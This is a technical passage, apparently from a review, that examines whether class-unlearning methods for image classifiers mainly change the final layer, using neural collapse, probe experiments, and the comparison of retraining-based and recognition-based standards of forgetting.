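$$(K-1)\lambda(\beta-\alpha) = \frac{1-s}{K-1} - (1-p).$$

If $\beta$ were at least $\alpha$, the forgotten class would be at least as probable as the correct one on retained pictures, so $p$ would be at most $1/2$. With three or more classes, the right side would then be negative, which is a contradiction. So $\alpha > \beta$, and the retained classes are still classified correctly. A similar comparison shows that the forget row still reverses.

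Solving both versions numerically for the tetrahedron with $\lambda = 0.05$ gives these logits:

| Logit | Weights as printed | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Retained picture, correct class | 3.28 | 1.95 |
| Retained picture, forgotten class | 4.83 | 1.42 |
| Forget picture, forgotten class | −14.50 | −4.26 |
| Forget picture, each retained class | 4.83 | 1.42 |

Both versions forget the class, but only the second keeps the others.

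### From cosines to logits

Gao and colleagues prove a corollary that this configuration has zero forget accuracy on the training pictures if the model picks the class whose weight row has the highest cosine with the features. The forget row points in the opposite direction from $\mu_f$, so its cosine is $-1$, and any row that points in another direction has a higher cosine.

A network compares logits, which also depend on the lengths of the rows. For forget pictures, this leads to the same conclusion as the cosine rule. If the forget row is $-g\mu_f$ with $g > 0$, the forgotten class has a logit of $-g$ and each retained class has $g/(K-1)$. The corollary doesn't cover retained pictures. With the printed weights, the cosine rule still classifies the retained pictures in the example correctly, but the logits put all of them in the forgotten class.

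Another weak point in the derivation is the assumption that all retained classes behave alike. The paper supports this assumption with a lemma whose proof relies on the equation $c\,e^x = x$ having only one solution. That is true for retained pictures, where $c$ is negative. For forget pictures $c$ is positive, and the equation can have two solutions, such as about 0.26 and 2.54 when $c = 0.2$.

Other solutions can therefore exist, in which the classifier assigns most forget pictures to one retained class. In the example with $\lambda = 0.05$, the symmetric solution is a saddle point for both sets of weights, and tilting one retained row towards $\mu_4$ and another away from it lowers the objective.

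The main claim survives without symmetry. At any point where the gradient of the printed objective is zero,

$$\lambda\, w_f \cdot \mu_f = \frac{\bar r}{K-1} - (1-s),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average probability of the forgotten class on retained pictures. With three or more classes, the first term is below $1/2$, so the whole expression is negative whenever $s$ is at most $1/2$. The forget row then points away from its mean. Because the rows sum to zero, the logits on a forget picture do too, so a negative logit for the forgotten class means that some other class has a positive one. Forget accuracy is zero.

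In practice, unlearning runs stop long before this point. Gao and colleagues ran NegGrad+ for only three epochs and limited the size of each gradient. But even the first step from a collapsed network subtracts some of the forget class's mean from the forget row and adds a little of it to the other rows.

These short runs, when applied to the final layer alone, removed one CIFAR-10 class completely and kept retain accuracy at 93.08%. When they removed ten CIFAR-100 classes the same way, retain accuracy fell from 74.47% to 66.85%. Reversing several rows at once may have caused this drop, though the paper doesn't test this. Lowering the ten classes' biases instead could not have reduced retain accuracy.

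### What collapse adds

Lowering the forget class's bias works for any classifier, so forget accuracy can reach zero without neural collapse. Collapse makes the outcome of training predictable, because each class reduces to one vector and the gradients of the forget row then combine into a multiple of the forget class's mean. Without collapse, the best new row would depend on the spread of every class, and there would be no simple formula for it.

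Neural collapse also explains why the forgotten class remains easy to find. If the features had collapsed before the edit, those of class $f$ pictures still form a tight cluster, as far from the other clusters as the geometry permits. The nearest-class-mean rule still classifies these pictures correctly, and so does a new weight row along $\mu_f - \mu_G$ with a suitable bias.

Collapse also permits a tidier edit. *POUR* (2025) proves that a simplex ETF remains one when a projection removes the direction of one of its vectors. In the example, projecting out $\mu_4$ flattens the tetrahedron into an equilateral triangle formed by the other three means. One can build this projection into the final layer by replacing $W$ with

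$$W\big(I - \mu_4\mu_4^\top\big)$$

and deleting the output unit of class 4. The retained classes keep their leads of $4/3$ over each other, and a collapsed picture of class 4 gets a logit of 0 for all three, so the layer has no preference between them. *POUR* uses the geometry to change the features themselves, but as an edit to $W$ it leaves them as they were.

### Linear filtration

In *Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) proposed removing a class through the final layer, with uses such as face recognition in mind. Their proposal came before the work on neural collapse.

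Their method transforms the logits and then merges the transformation into the weights. Let $a_j$ be the average logit vector for pictures of class $j$, and let $A$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. For each retained class, the new average should be $a_j$ without the entry of the forgotten class. For the forgotten class, it should be some chosen vector $z$ with $K-1$ entries. Put these new averages into the columns of a matrix $B_z$. The filter and the new final layer are then

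$$F_z = B_z A^{-1}, \qquad W_z = F_z W.$$

The new layer has $K-1$ rows, and the owner can delete the old layer. Computing $A$ requires only a few images per class. In tests on CIFAR-10, ten images per class gave most of the benefit.

The choice of $z$ determines what happens to the forget pictures. If $z$ is $a_f$ without its own entry, the filter only removes the output unit, which Baumhauer and colleagues call the naive method. They recommend normalisation, which adds a constant to all entries of that $z$ so that their average matches the average for the retained classes. In the four-class example, this raises the remaining logits of a class 4 picture from $-1/3$ to $1/9$.

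One experiment tested how well each version imitates retraining. It used 100 small convolutional networks that were trained on all of CIFAR-10 and then had the airplane class removed, and another 100 that were trained without airplanes from the start. Attack models tried to tell from the logits which kind of network had produced them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a nearest-neighbour attack scored 0.609 on airplane pictures against the naive method and 0.146 against normalisation.

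Normalisation didn't change a single predicted label compared with the naive method. The algebra explains why. Let $P$ be the matrix that deletes the forgotten entry from a logit vector $v$. The filtered logits are

$$F_z v = P v + \big(A^{-1}v\big)_f\,\big(z - P a_f\big).$$

Under normalisation, $z - Pa_f$ has the same number in every entry, so the filter adds the same amount to all $K-1$ logits. This shift doesn't affect the softmax, so the probabilities are the same as if the output unit had been cut off. Normalisation therefore protects against the attacks only when the attacker sees the raw logits. A random $z$ shifts the logits by different amounts, which changed 20.1% of the labels and lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 64.8%.

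This method inverts $A$, which collapse can make impossible. In the four-class example, the columns of $A$ sum to zero, so $A$ has no inverse. The same happens in any fully collapsed network without biases, because its weight rows sum to zero. A pseudo-inverse avoids this problem. Real networks are never fully collapsed, but $A^{-1}$ can still become very sensitive to small errors in the averages.

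Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledged that the main limitation of their approach was its "shallowness". They distinguished unlearning, where the model's parameters look as if it had never seen the data, from weak unlearning, where only its outputs do. They described how someone could abuse the weaker definition by training a new model without the deleted data and using it to answer every query, while secretly keeping the old model.

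Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the same idea within a single network. For any unlearned model, they construct a second model with identical outputs. Its hidden layer also contains all the original model's features, but the weights connecting those features to the output are zero. Testing the outputs therefore can't distinguish the two models, however many pictures are used.

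## Do unlearning methods mainly change the final layer?

Editing the final layer can make a network stop predicting a class, but ordinary unlearning methods may work differently. Most of them update every layer, so they could also remove the class from the features. Gao and colleagues tested this by measuring each unlearned model's accuracy through its own final layer and then from its features alone.

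They applied seven unlearning methods to their ResNets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They removed a single class or several (three on CIFAR-10, ten on CIFAR-100 and twenty on Tiny-ImageNet), and each setting covers five to ten choices of class. The gradient-based methods ran for only three epochs, on networks that had trained for up to 300.

The table gives average test accuracy with one CIFAR-10 class removed. The last three columns all concern that class.

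| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 93.98% | 94.02% | 93.99% |
| SalUn | 93.19% | 0.00% | 92.57% | 93.70% |
| Random labels | 92.93% | 0.00% | 92.49% | 80.25% |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 94.26% | 47.67% | 89.71% | 89.63% |
| UNSIR | 91.84% | 0.48% | 85.29% | 62.72% |
| SCRUB | 91.37% | 0.00% | 74.79% | 55.30% |
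| NegGrad+ | 92.85% | 0.00% | 67.09% | 52.00% |
| SVD projection | 92.02% | 0.00% | 61.80% | 34.54% |

After unlearning with random labels or SalUn, the network never predicts the forgotten class, but a new linear classifier (a probe) trained on its features recognises the class almost as often as before. With SalUn, the features of that class's images also still cluster around their own class mean. The other methods change the features more, but even SVD projection leaves a probe accuracy of 61.80%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

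The gap between output and features also appears on the harder datasets. With twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, random labels lowered forget accuracy to 0.98%, while the probe still scored 57.82%, compared with 66.08% on the original features. With one CIFAR-100 class removed, the probe's score rose from 75.00% to 79.00% after random labels. The increase may be due to chance, because the averages cover only five classes with 100 test pictures each, and accuracy varied widely between classes.

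Gao and colleagues also tested three of the methods on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. With one Tiny-ImageNet class removed, forget accuracy was 7.20% for random labels, 7.60% for SalUn and 0.00% for NegGrad+. The probe scored 82.80%, 81.60% and 75.20% for these models, and 81.20% for the original model. This is weaker evidence because the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes all the Tiny-ImageNet classes. Its features could have separated the forgotten class before it trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

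### Why random labels leave the class in place

Gao and colleagues closely tracked one run that used random labels to unlearn the airplane class in CIFAR-10. Forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while probe accuracy and nearest-class-mean accuracy stayed almost level for the whole run.

Neural collapse is a likely explanation. If each forget picture gets a random label from the $K-1$ retained classes, the network cannot predict a picture's label without memorising it, so the best it can do is give every retained class the same probability. In a collapsed network, the retained logits on a forget picture are already equal, so only the logit of class $f$ needs to fall, and changing $w_f$ or $b_f$ is enough. This can happen quickly because the forget pictures have nearly identical features and their gradients all push $w_f$ the same way.

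Afterwards, there is little left to move the features. Averaged over the random labels, gradient descent pushes the features of a forget picture in the direction

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq f} w_j - \sum_k p_k w_k.$$

This is zero once $p_f$ is zero and the retained classes are equally probable.

NegGrad+ raises the loss on forget pictures, which pushes their features in the direction

$$\sum_k p_k w_k - w_f.$$

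At the start $p_f$ is close to 1, so the push is close to zero. It grows as the class disappears from the output, and it continues after forget accuracy reaches zero. SCRUB has nearly the same effect, because moving away from an original model that was almost certain of class $f$ means lowering $p_f$ without limit. The probe results fit this account. The two methods that use random labels, including SalUn, left the class easiest to find, while NegGrad+ and SCRUB made it considerably harder to find.

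### Did the weights move, or the features?

For models unlearning a single CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues measured each class's NC3 distance, which is the distance between its final-layer weight row and its centred feature mean. The distance stayed about the same for the retained classes and rose sharply for the forgotten class. They call this feature-classifier misalignment and conclude that the models reach zero forget accuracy by changing only the final-layer weights.

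A larger NC3 distance doesn't prove that a method mainly changed the final layer, because the distance also grows if the weight row stays still and the class mean moves. In the four-class example, if the final layer stays fixed and the features of class 4 move from $\mu_4$ to $-\mu_4$, the logits of a class 4 picture become $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, -1)$, so forget accuracy is zero. The four classes form four separate clusters, so a linear probe and the nearest-class-mean rule would still classify every picture correctly. The row $w_4$ now points directly away from the centred mean of its class, which gives the largest possible NC3 distance, 2.

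The retained classes would lose some alignment too, because moving one class shifts the global mean. The cosine between each retained class's final-layer row and its centred mean falls to 0.87 with four classes, but only to 0.98 with ten. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network whose final layer never changed could produce much the same pattern of results on it.

A more direct test would be to attach the original final layer to the unlearned model's earlier layers. If accuracy on the forgotten class recovered, the change must have been in the final layer. Gao and colleagues don't report this test for the full-model methods.

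*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) freezes the final layer and trains only the earlier layers to forget. The Boundary Expand method performed much worse under this restriction, which the paper takes as a sign that it normally works mainly through the final layer. That is plausible, since Boundary Expand adds a temporary output unit for the pictures to be forgotten. The result doesn't carry over to methods that don't change the set of output units.

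### The same methods on the final layer alone

In their most decisive experiment, Gao and colleagues repeated the seven methods with every layer frozen except the last. Each cell below gives retain accuracy, then forget accuracy.

| Method | One CIFAR-10 class, full model | One CIFAR-10 class, final layer | Ten CIFAR-100 classes, full model | Ten CIFAR-100 classes, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
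| Retain-only fine-tuning | 94.26 / 47.67 | 93.20 / 0.00 | 74.53 / 64.96 | 73.51 / 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 / 0.00 | 93.08 / 0.00 | 70.80 / 0.28 | 66.85 / 0.00 |
| Random labels | 92.93 / 0.00 | 93.39 / 0.00 | 72.19 / 0.00 | 74.09 / 2.32 |
| SalUn | 93.19 / 0.00 | 93.38 / 0.00 | 72.92 / 0.06 | 73.98 / 4.18 |
| SVD projection | 92.02 / 0.00 | 93.53 / 0.01 | 73.10 / 55.56 | 74.13 / 50.56 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 / 0.00 | 93.12 / 0.00 | 74.56 / 0.32 | 74.01 / 0.00 |
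| UNSIR | 91.84 / 0.48 | 94.48 / 0.00 | 73.58 / 14.58 | 74.27 / 0.52 |

With the earlier layers frozen, all seven methods brought forget accuracy to 0.01% or less when removing one CIFAR-10 class. Six of them also had higher retain accuracy than when they updated the whole network. UNSIR gained the most. It deliberately damages the network before repairing it, and freezing the earlier layers protects the features from that damage.

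Retain-only fine-tuning gave the odd result. The model forgot the class completely when only the final layer could change, but still recognised it about half the time when the whole network could change. The full-network results also varied greatly between classes, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The paper's tables of training settings have no separate entry for the final-layer runs, so a different learning rate or a longer run may explain some of the gap.

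SVD projection failed to remove several classes at once. With three CIFAR-10 classes, forget accuracy was still 68.45% when the method was applied to only the final layer and 57.43% when it was applied to the full model. Since it failed both ways, restricting it to the final layer can't be the main problem.

NegGrad+ is the clearest case where restricting unlearning to the final layer seems to hurt. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, the final-layer version's retain accuracy was about four points lower than the full-model version's. It also varied much more with which ten classes were removed, with a standard deviation of 6.25 points compared with 1.03 for the full model.

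A few final-layer runs also left forget accuracy above zero. With one CIFAR-100 class removed, SCRUB left an average of 5.00%, with a standard deviation of 9.01 points, which suggests that it failed on one or two of the five classes and succeeded on the rest. The remaining accuracy comes from the methods rather than from a limit on what changing the final layer can do, because the BiasShift edit by Zheng and colleagues reached zero by changing only biases.

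### How much else changes?

The final-layer runs show that changing the final layer is enough for almost everything that forget and retain accuracy measure. But when the methods can update the whole network, only some of them change little outside the final layer.

NegGrad+ is the clearest counterexample. When it was used to forget one CIFAR-10 class, the probe's error on that class rose from 6% to 33%. The error would have stayed at 6% if the features had been frozen. On the retained classes, the probe's error rose only from 6% to 8%, so the features lost information mainly about the forgotten class. SCRUB raised the error on the forgotten class to 25% and SVD projection raised it to 38%, also with much smaller increases on the retained classes.

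Random labels and SalUn seem to change mainly the final layer, since their probe errors on the forgotten class were below 8%. But random labels also lowered nearest-class-mean accuracy from 93.99% to 80.25%, so the features changed somewhat too.

The changes were smaller on CIFAR-100. Removing one class with NegGrad+ lowered probe accuracy from 75.00% to 67.20%, and SCRUB lowered it to 72.40%. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) shows that a probe also recognises the forgotten classes in models retrained without them.

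### Measuring the information that remains

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions with different tools in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*. They first built head distillation, a method that trains only the final layer to reproduce the original model's output probabilities after the forgotten class's logit is set to minus infinity. Lowering that class's bias alone can bring the output arbitrarily close to this target.

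Head distillation leaves the original model's features unchanged. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it took 6.2 seconds, while the five methods it was compared with took about three to six minutes. It removed the class completely and had a test accuracy of 95.22%, compared with 95.64% for the retrained reference. It came closer to the retrained reference than the other five methods on a membership inference attack, and it came second on a measure of distance between output probabilities.

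Jeon and colleagues then replaced the final layer of various unlearned models with a random one and trained the new layer on 2% of the training data, or about 100 pictures per class. Accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 82% for models unlearned with SalUn or random labels, but reached no more than 41% for the retrained reference model. Other researchers have also restored supposedly forgotten classes.

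Their main measure, the Information Difference Index (IDI), looks at several layers instead of only the last features. For each layer $\ell$, they estimate the mutual information $I_\ell$ between the layer's output and a yes-or-no label for whether the picture belongs to the forget set. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. To estimate it, they freeze the network up to layer $\ell$ and train fresh copies of the later layers to tell forget pictures from retained ones. Unlike a linear probe, this can pick up information that no straight boundary would reveal. The index compares the unlearned model ($u$) with the original ($o$) and the retrained reference ($r$):

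$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{u} - I_\ell^{r}\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{o} - I_\ell^{r}\big)}.$$

An IDI of 1 means the layers hold as much information about the forget set as they do in the original model, and 0 means they hold as much as they do in the retrained reference. Head distillation scores exactly 1 by construction. The table shows IDI alongside Gao and colleagues' probe accuracy for the four methods that both papers tested in the same form. The ImageNet-1K column gives results for removing five classes from a ResNet-50.

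| Method | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 92.57% | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 92.49% | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 89.71% | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | −0.056 | 0.517 |

On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the methods in the same order, though the research groups trained their models separately. Plain gradient ascent, a method related to NegGrad+ that only raises the loss on the forget set, had an IDI of 0.334. SCRUB left about as little information as retraining does, so it changed more than the final layer.

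The methods rank differently on ImageNet-1K. There, SCRUB kept about half of the extra information, while retain-only fine-tuning removed nearly all of it. SalUn's index fell from 0.936 on CIFAR-10 to 0.343, though it also forgot less completely, and its model still classified about 10% of the forget set correctly. CIFAR-10 results alone are therefore not enough to classify a method as shallow or deep.

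### Comparing features directly

Neither a probe nor IDI can detect the change in the earlier example, where a whole class moved to the opposite side of feature space. Detecting it requires comparing the new features with the old ones. Kim, Cha and Kim (2026) did this in *Are we truly forgetting?* using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar each picture's features are to every other picture's and compares the resulting patterns between two networks. Rotating or rescaling all the features together doesn't change the result, but moving one class relative to the others does.

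The 2025 preprint *Are We Truly Forgetting?* tests the unlearning of 100 to 300 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. Several methods produced features that were closer to the original model's than to the retrained reference model's. This similarity is better evidence for the final-layer explanation than a high probe score, because it makes a large rearrangement of the features less likely.

At this scale, gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn instead degraded the features in general. Kim and colleagues conclude that current methods tend either to damage the features badly or to change little besides the final layer. They also propose a harder test, which uses the features for a new task whose classes resemble the forgotten ones. A model that still has its original features should do unusually well on this task.

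### Is a low bias a sign of shallow forgetting?

In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) looked for signs of suppression in the final layer. When they removed the cat class from a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, several unlearning methods pushed that class's bias far below zero. In a related test with frogs as the forgotten class, they compared distances between features in the deepest layer. Some methods preserved more of the frog class's structure than retraining did, and others distorted the retained classes.

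A score called selectivity combines both kinds of failure. It is the drop in a linear probe's ability to tell forget pictures from retained ones, minus the drop in its accuracy on the retained classes. Setting the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity doesn't change the features, so its selectivity is exactly zero. When cats and dogs were removed together, most existing methods scored close to zero or below, which means they either left the two classes in the features or did as much harm to the retained classes.

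The bias is the least reliable part of this diagnosis. Hatami and colleagues note that a strongly negative bias doesn't show whether unlearning has succeeded. Their retrained reference model also had a strong bias shift, so a low bias alone can't distinguish suppression in the final layer from a change in the features. A normal bias proves little either, because the weight row can rotate instead.

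SalUn's effect also depends heavily on the training settings. When Hatami and colleagues used it to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, retain accuracy fell from 84.80% to 63.96%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with the same architecture and dataset, it fell by less than one point. Hatami and colleagues ran SalUn for ten epochs and Gao and colleagues for three, and the original networks also differed. SalUn's near-perfect probe score therefore comes from a short, gentle run, and the method can change a network far more when it runs for longer.

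## If a probe still finds the class, has the model failed to forget it?

After unlearning with SalUn or random labels, a probe still recognises the forgotten CIFAR-10 class about 92% of the time. This score alone doesn't show that the model failed to forget, because a probe can also score high on a network that never trained on the class. The 92% is hard to interpret without that network's score for comparison.

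### Probe scores of retrained networks

Gao and colleagues retrained their ResNets from scratch without the forgotten classes. These networks had a forget accuracy of exactly zero when classifying with their own final layers. The table shows how often a probe and the nearest-class-mean rule recognised test pictures of the forgotten classes from the networks' features.

| Dataset | Classes removed | Original, probe | Retrained, probe | Retrained, nearest class mean |
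|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.02% | 77.35% | 47.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.00% | 67.33% | 37.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.00% | 85.20% | 70.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.90% | 60.94% | 43.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 60.80% | 46.40% | 71.20% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 66.08% | 30.36% | 44.30% |

With one CIFAR-10 class left out of training, the probe scored 77.35%, far above guessing. With one CIFAR-100 class left out, it scored an average of ten points higher on the retrained networks than on the original ones, which had trained on the class. That average covers only five classes, but *Forgotten but Recognizable* reports a similar result. It combines the probe's error on the forgotten class with its accuracy on the others into one score. A lower score means the class is easier to recognise. For one CIFAR-100 class, the score was 43.8 for the original networks and 29.9 for the retrained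 ones, though it varied widely between classes.

*Forgotten but Recognizable* also rules out the simplest explanation, that a probe with enough labelled pictures can learn any class from any features. On CIFAR-100, a probe recognised the forgotten classes 75.50% of the time from the features of a retrained ResNet-18, but only 4.61% from those of a randomly initialised one. Across many datasets and networks, the forgotten classes were easier to recognise when the original model was more accurate on the remaining classes. The probe's score also rose during retraining as the network became more accurate.

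Pretraining raises the score further. Gao and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A probe recognised the missing class 97.71% of the time, compared with 98.17% when the transformer had trained on all ten. Here "retrained" means only that the model was fine-tuned without the CIFAR-10 pictures of the class. Its pretraining data still contained many similar objects.

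### Why features separate classes they were not trained on

Features learned for some classes also help with others, as in the earlier example of cars and trucks. In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) try to explain why a network trained on many classes can learn new ones from a few labelled pictures. They argue that the tight clusters formed in neural collapse carry over to new pictures and even to new classes.

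They measure tightness for one pair of classes at a time:

$$V(i,j) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_i + \operatorname{Var}_j}{2\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_i$ is the average squared distance of class $i$'s features from their mean. A small $V$ makes classification easy. Suppose both classes have variance $v$ and their means are a distance $D$ apart, so $V = v/D^2$. The nearest-class-mean rule can confuse them only on pictures that lie at least $D/2$ from their own mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $4v/D^2 = 4V$ of the pictures lie that far away. If $V$ is 0.02, the rule gets at most 8% wrong.

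For new pictures of the training classes, Galanti and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \le (V_{\text{train}} + B)(1 + A)^2,$$

where $A$ and $B$ typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training pictures per class. They extend the argument to new classes by treating both the training classes and the new ones as random draws from the same pool. The network then needs many training classes as well as many pictures of each. According to Kothapalli, a single anomalous pair of new classes could make one version of the bound useless. A later version for ReLU networks avoids this by using the average of $V$ over the training classes.

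A class left out of CIFAR-100 fits this picture fairly well, because the network still trains on 99 other classes from the same dataset, compared with only nine for CIFAR-10. The nearest-class-mean rule recognises the missing CIFAR-10 class only 47.06% of the time, so its features are far from forming a tight cluster, even though a probe can separate most of them.

A probe can also succeed merely because the forgotten class's pictures look unlike every retained class. If we retrain the four-class example without class 4, the three remaining means form an equilateral triangle, and a picture of class 1 has logits $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Suppose the pictures of class 4 resemble none of the three classes and land at the centre, where all three logits are 0. A probe can add a fourth class with a weight row of zeros and a bias of $\tfrac12$. Class 4 then has the highest logit at the centre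 but not on any retained picture, so the probe scores 100% by treating class 4 as "none of the above".

This would not work for two missing classes that both land at the centre, because the probe would also have to tell them apart. That probably helps explain why the retrained networks' scores fall when more classes are missing, for example from 85.20% to 60.94% on CIFAR-100. Another likely reason is that the ten missing CIFAR-100 classes came from two groups of related classes, so the network was also trained without the classes most closely related to each one.

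The probe's accuracy on the retained classes fits the same explanation. In the network retrained without one CIFAR-100 class, the original final layer got 76.01% of the retained pictures right and the probe got 74.09%, a difference of about 190 of 9,900 test pictures. If the probe mistook most of these for the missing class, it was wrong more often than right when it used that label, since it recognised only about 85 of the 100 real examples. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues don't break down the errors. Forget accuracy alone would not reveal such mistakes.

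### A retrained network that scores 45%

*Erased, but Not Gone* also used a ResNet-18 and removed one CIFAR-10 class, but its retrained network had a much lower probe score, 45.14%. The table also shows how similar each model's features for the forgotten class are to those of ten retrained networks, measured by centred kernel alignment (maximum 1).

| Model | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, retained classes | Similarity to retrained networks |
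|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20% | 98.11% | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 45.14% | 98.26% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 46.02% | 98.08% | 0.517 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.38% | 85.19% | 0.443 |
| UNSIR | 54.18% | 23.91% | 0.017 |
| SSD | 70.24% | 97.37% | 0.603 |
| POUR-D | 70.24% | 96.50% | 0.630 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68% | 97.45% | 0.087 |
| POUR-P | 83.38% | 98.10% | 0.627 |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, Amnesiac trains on random wrong labels, and POUR-P and POUR-D are two versions of POUR. All four reduced forget accuracy to 0.02% or less, yet their probe scores were 25 to 38 points above the retrained network's. These results do seem to show that a high probe score means the network still holds some information about the class.

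The two papers' scores for retrained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 thus differ by 32 points. The choice of class cannot explain this gap. Gao and colleagues left out each of the ten classes in turn, and the standard deviation of the ten scores was 4.55 points. No number in a set of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from the average, so even their lowest score was at least 63.7%. That minimum also applies to their score for airplanes, the class that *Erased, but Not Gone* apparently left out.

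Two other differences should have made the gap smaller. *Erased, but Not Gone* scores its probe on the forget set, whose pictures the probe was trained on, while Gao and colleagues used test pictures. It also starts its networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which should give them more general features.

A more likely cause is the probe in *Erased, but Not Gone*, which was trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of only 0.001. Training may have stopped before the probe learned the unfamiliar class, whose features are less distinct than those of the other nine. Jeon and colleagues' retrained reference also scored low with a new final layer trained on little data. Gao and colleagues do not report their probe's settings, so a direct comparison is impossible.

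Their Tiny-ImageNet results show how much the choice of linear classifier can matter. With twenty classes left out, the probe correctly classified 30.36% of the forgotten pictures, and the nearest-class-mean rule correctly classified 44.30% from the same features. But the rule was less accurate on the retained classes, at 59.37% against the probe's 65.21%. A probe score therefore depends on how the classifier divides its errors between forgotten and retained classes, as well as on what the features contain.

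The networks may differ too. Those in *Erased, but Not Gone* trained for up to 50 epochs after pretraining, while Gao and colleagues retrained theirs for up to 200. Since the probe's score rises during retraining, the shorter schedule could have lowered it. Running the same probe on both sets of networks would show how much of the gap comes from the probe and how much from the features.

### Ten retrained networks as the standard

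*Erased, but Not Gone* relies mainly on comparing features with those of retrained networks. Its first theorem, like Bhattacharjee and colleagues' construction, gives two networks with the same outputs but different features. Take a retrained network with features $h$ and final layer $W$. With ten classes and 512 features, there are at least 502 independent directions that $W$ ignores. Choose a vector $z_0$ in one of them and add it to the features of every forget picture:

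$$W(h + z_0) = Wh + Wz_0 = Wh.$$

The new network has the same outputs as the retrained one on every training picture. But if $z_0$ is long enough, a linear classifier that uses only the features' component along $z_0$ separates the forgotten class perfectly. A real network could add $z_0$ to the right pictures only if its earlier layers could still recognise the class.

Different features prove little by themselves, because the features of two networks retrained with different random seeds also differ. The paper retrained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs. Their similarity on the forgotten class mostly fell between 0.777 and 0.836. To allow for the small number of networks, the paper resampled them 10,000 times and counted how often each unlearned model fell outside the range. The models from all seven unlearning methods fell outside it every time. An eleventh retrained network, kept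 as a check, fell outside it less than 0.1% of the time.

This test and a probe give different results for SCRUB. SCRUB's probe score is within one point of retraining's, but its features for the forgotten class are less similar to the retrained networks' features than the original model's are. The probe scores may also match only in this setting, because SCRUB still classified 67.77% of the forget set correctly on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50.

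But low similarity to retraining does not show that the class survived. UNSIR has a similarity of 0.017 because it badly damaged the features in general, as its probe score of 23.91% on the retained classes shows. The paper treats a model outside the range as inconsistent with retraining, but it does not take falling inside the range as proof of complete forgetting.

The paper also compares the directions in which the average features moved. For each model, it computes the cosine between the shift from the original network's average and the shift that retraining produces. On the forgotten class, the cosine was 0.93 for SCRUB and 0.88 for SSD, close to the 0.96 of the held-back retrained network. On the retained classes, it was −0.28 for SCRUB and −0.34 for SSD, against 0.54 for the retrained network. The high values on the forgotten class are weaker evidence of successful unlearning than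 they appear, because both shifts start from the same original average, so a method that only shrinks that class's features towards zero can also score well.

### Two standards of forgetting

Whether a retrained network's 77% probe score counts as a failure depends on what forgetting is for. The influence standard requires that the deleted data no longer affect the model, so the retrained network is correct by definition and its probe score, whatever it is, becomes the target. *Erased, but Not Gone* takes this approach, though it doesn't present retraining as the only valid definition of forgetting. Jeon and colleagues' index also assigns its ideal value, zero, to the retrained reference.

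The recognition standard requires that nobody can train a classifier to recognise the class from the features. *Forgotten but Recognizable* calls this knowledge deletion and considers it necessary when a company gives its features to others. For example, a face recognition service might delete a person on request but keep supplying face features to customers. A customer with a few photographs of that person could then train a classifier to recognise them again.

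A network retrained without one CIFAR-100 class fully meets the influence standard, since the deleted pictures played no part in its training, but it fails the recognition standard badly because a probe recognises the class about 85% of the time. The two standards conflict even more in one face recognition test in *Forgotten but Recognizable*. The service in that test uses a fixed, pretrained feature extractor, so retraining changes only the final layer. The probe recognised the deleted person 98.89% of the time both before and after retraining.

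A model can also fail if a probe recognizes the forgotten classes too poorly. The erasure method in *Forgotten but Recognizable* brings a probe's accuracy on those classes close to zero, far below its accuracy on any retrained network. This meets the recognition standard for that probe, but the features differ from those that training without the data would have produced. Kurmanji and colleagues' warning about conspicuously high error also applies here, because anyone who finds that a probe works on every class except one can guess which class the owner removed.

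Gao and colleagues are somewhere between the two positions. They describe retraining as the gold standard but treat a lower probe score as better, even when it falls below the retrained network's. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ scored about ten points below retraining. They cite this as an example of how a method might outperform retraining, but under the influence standard the gap is an error.

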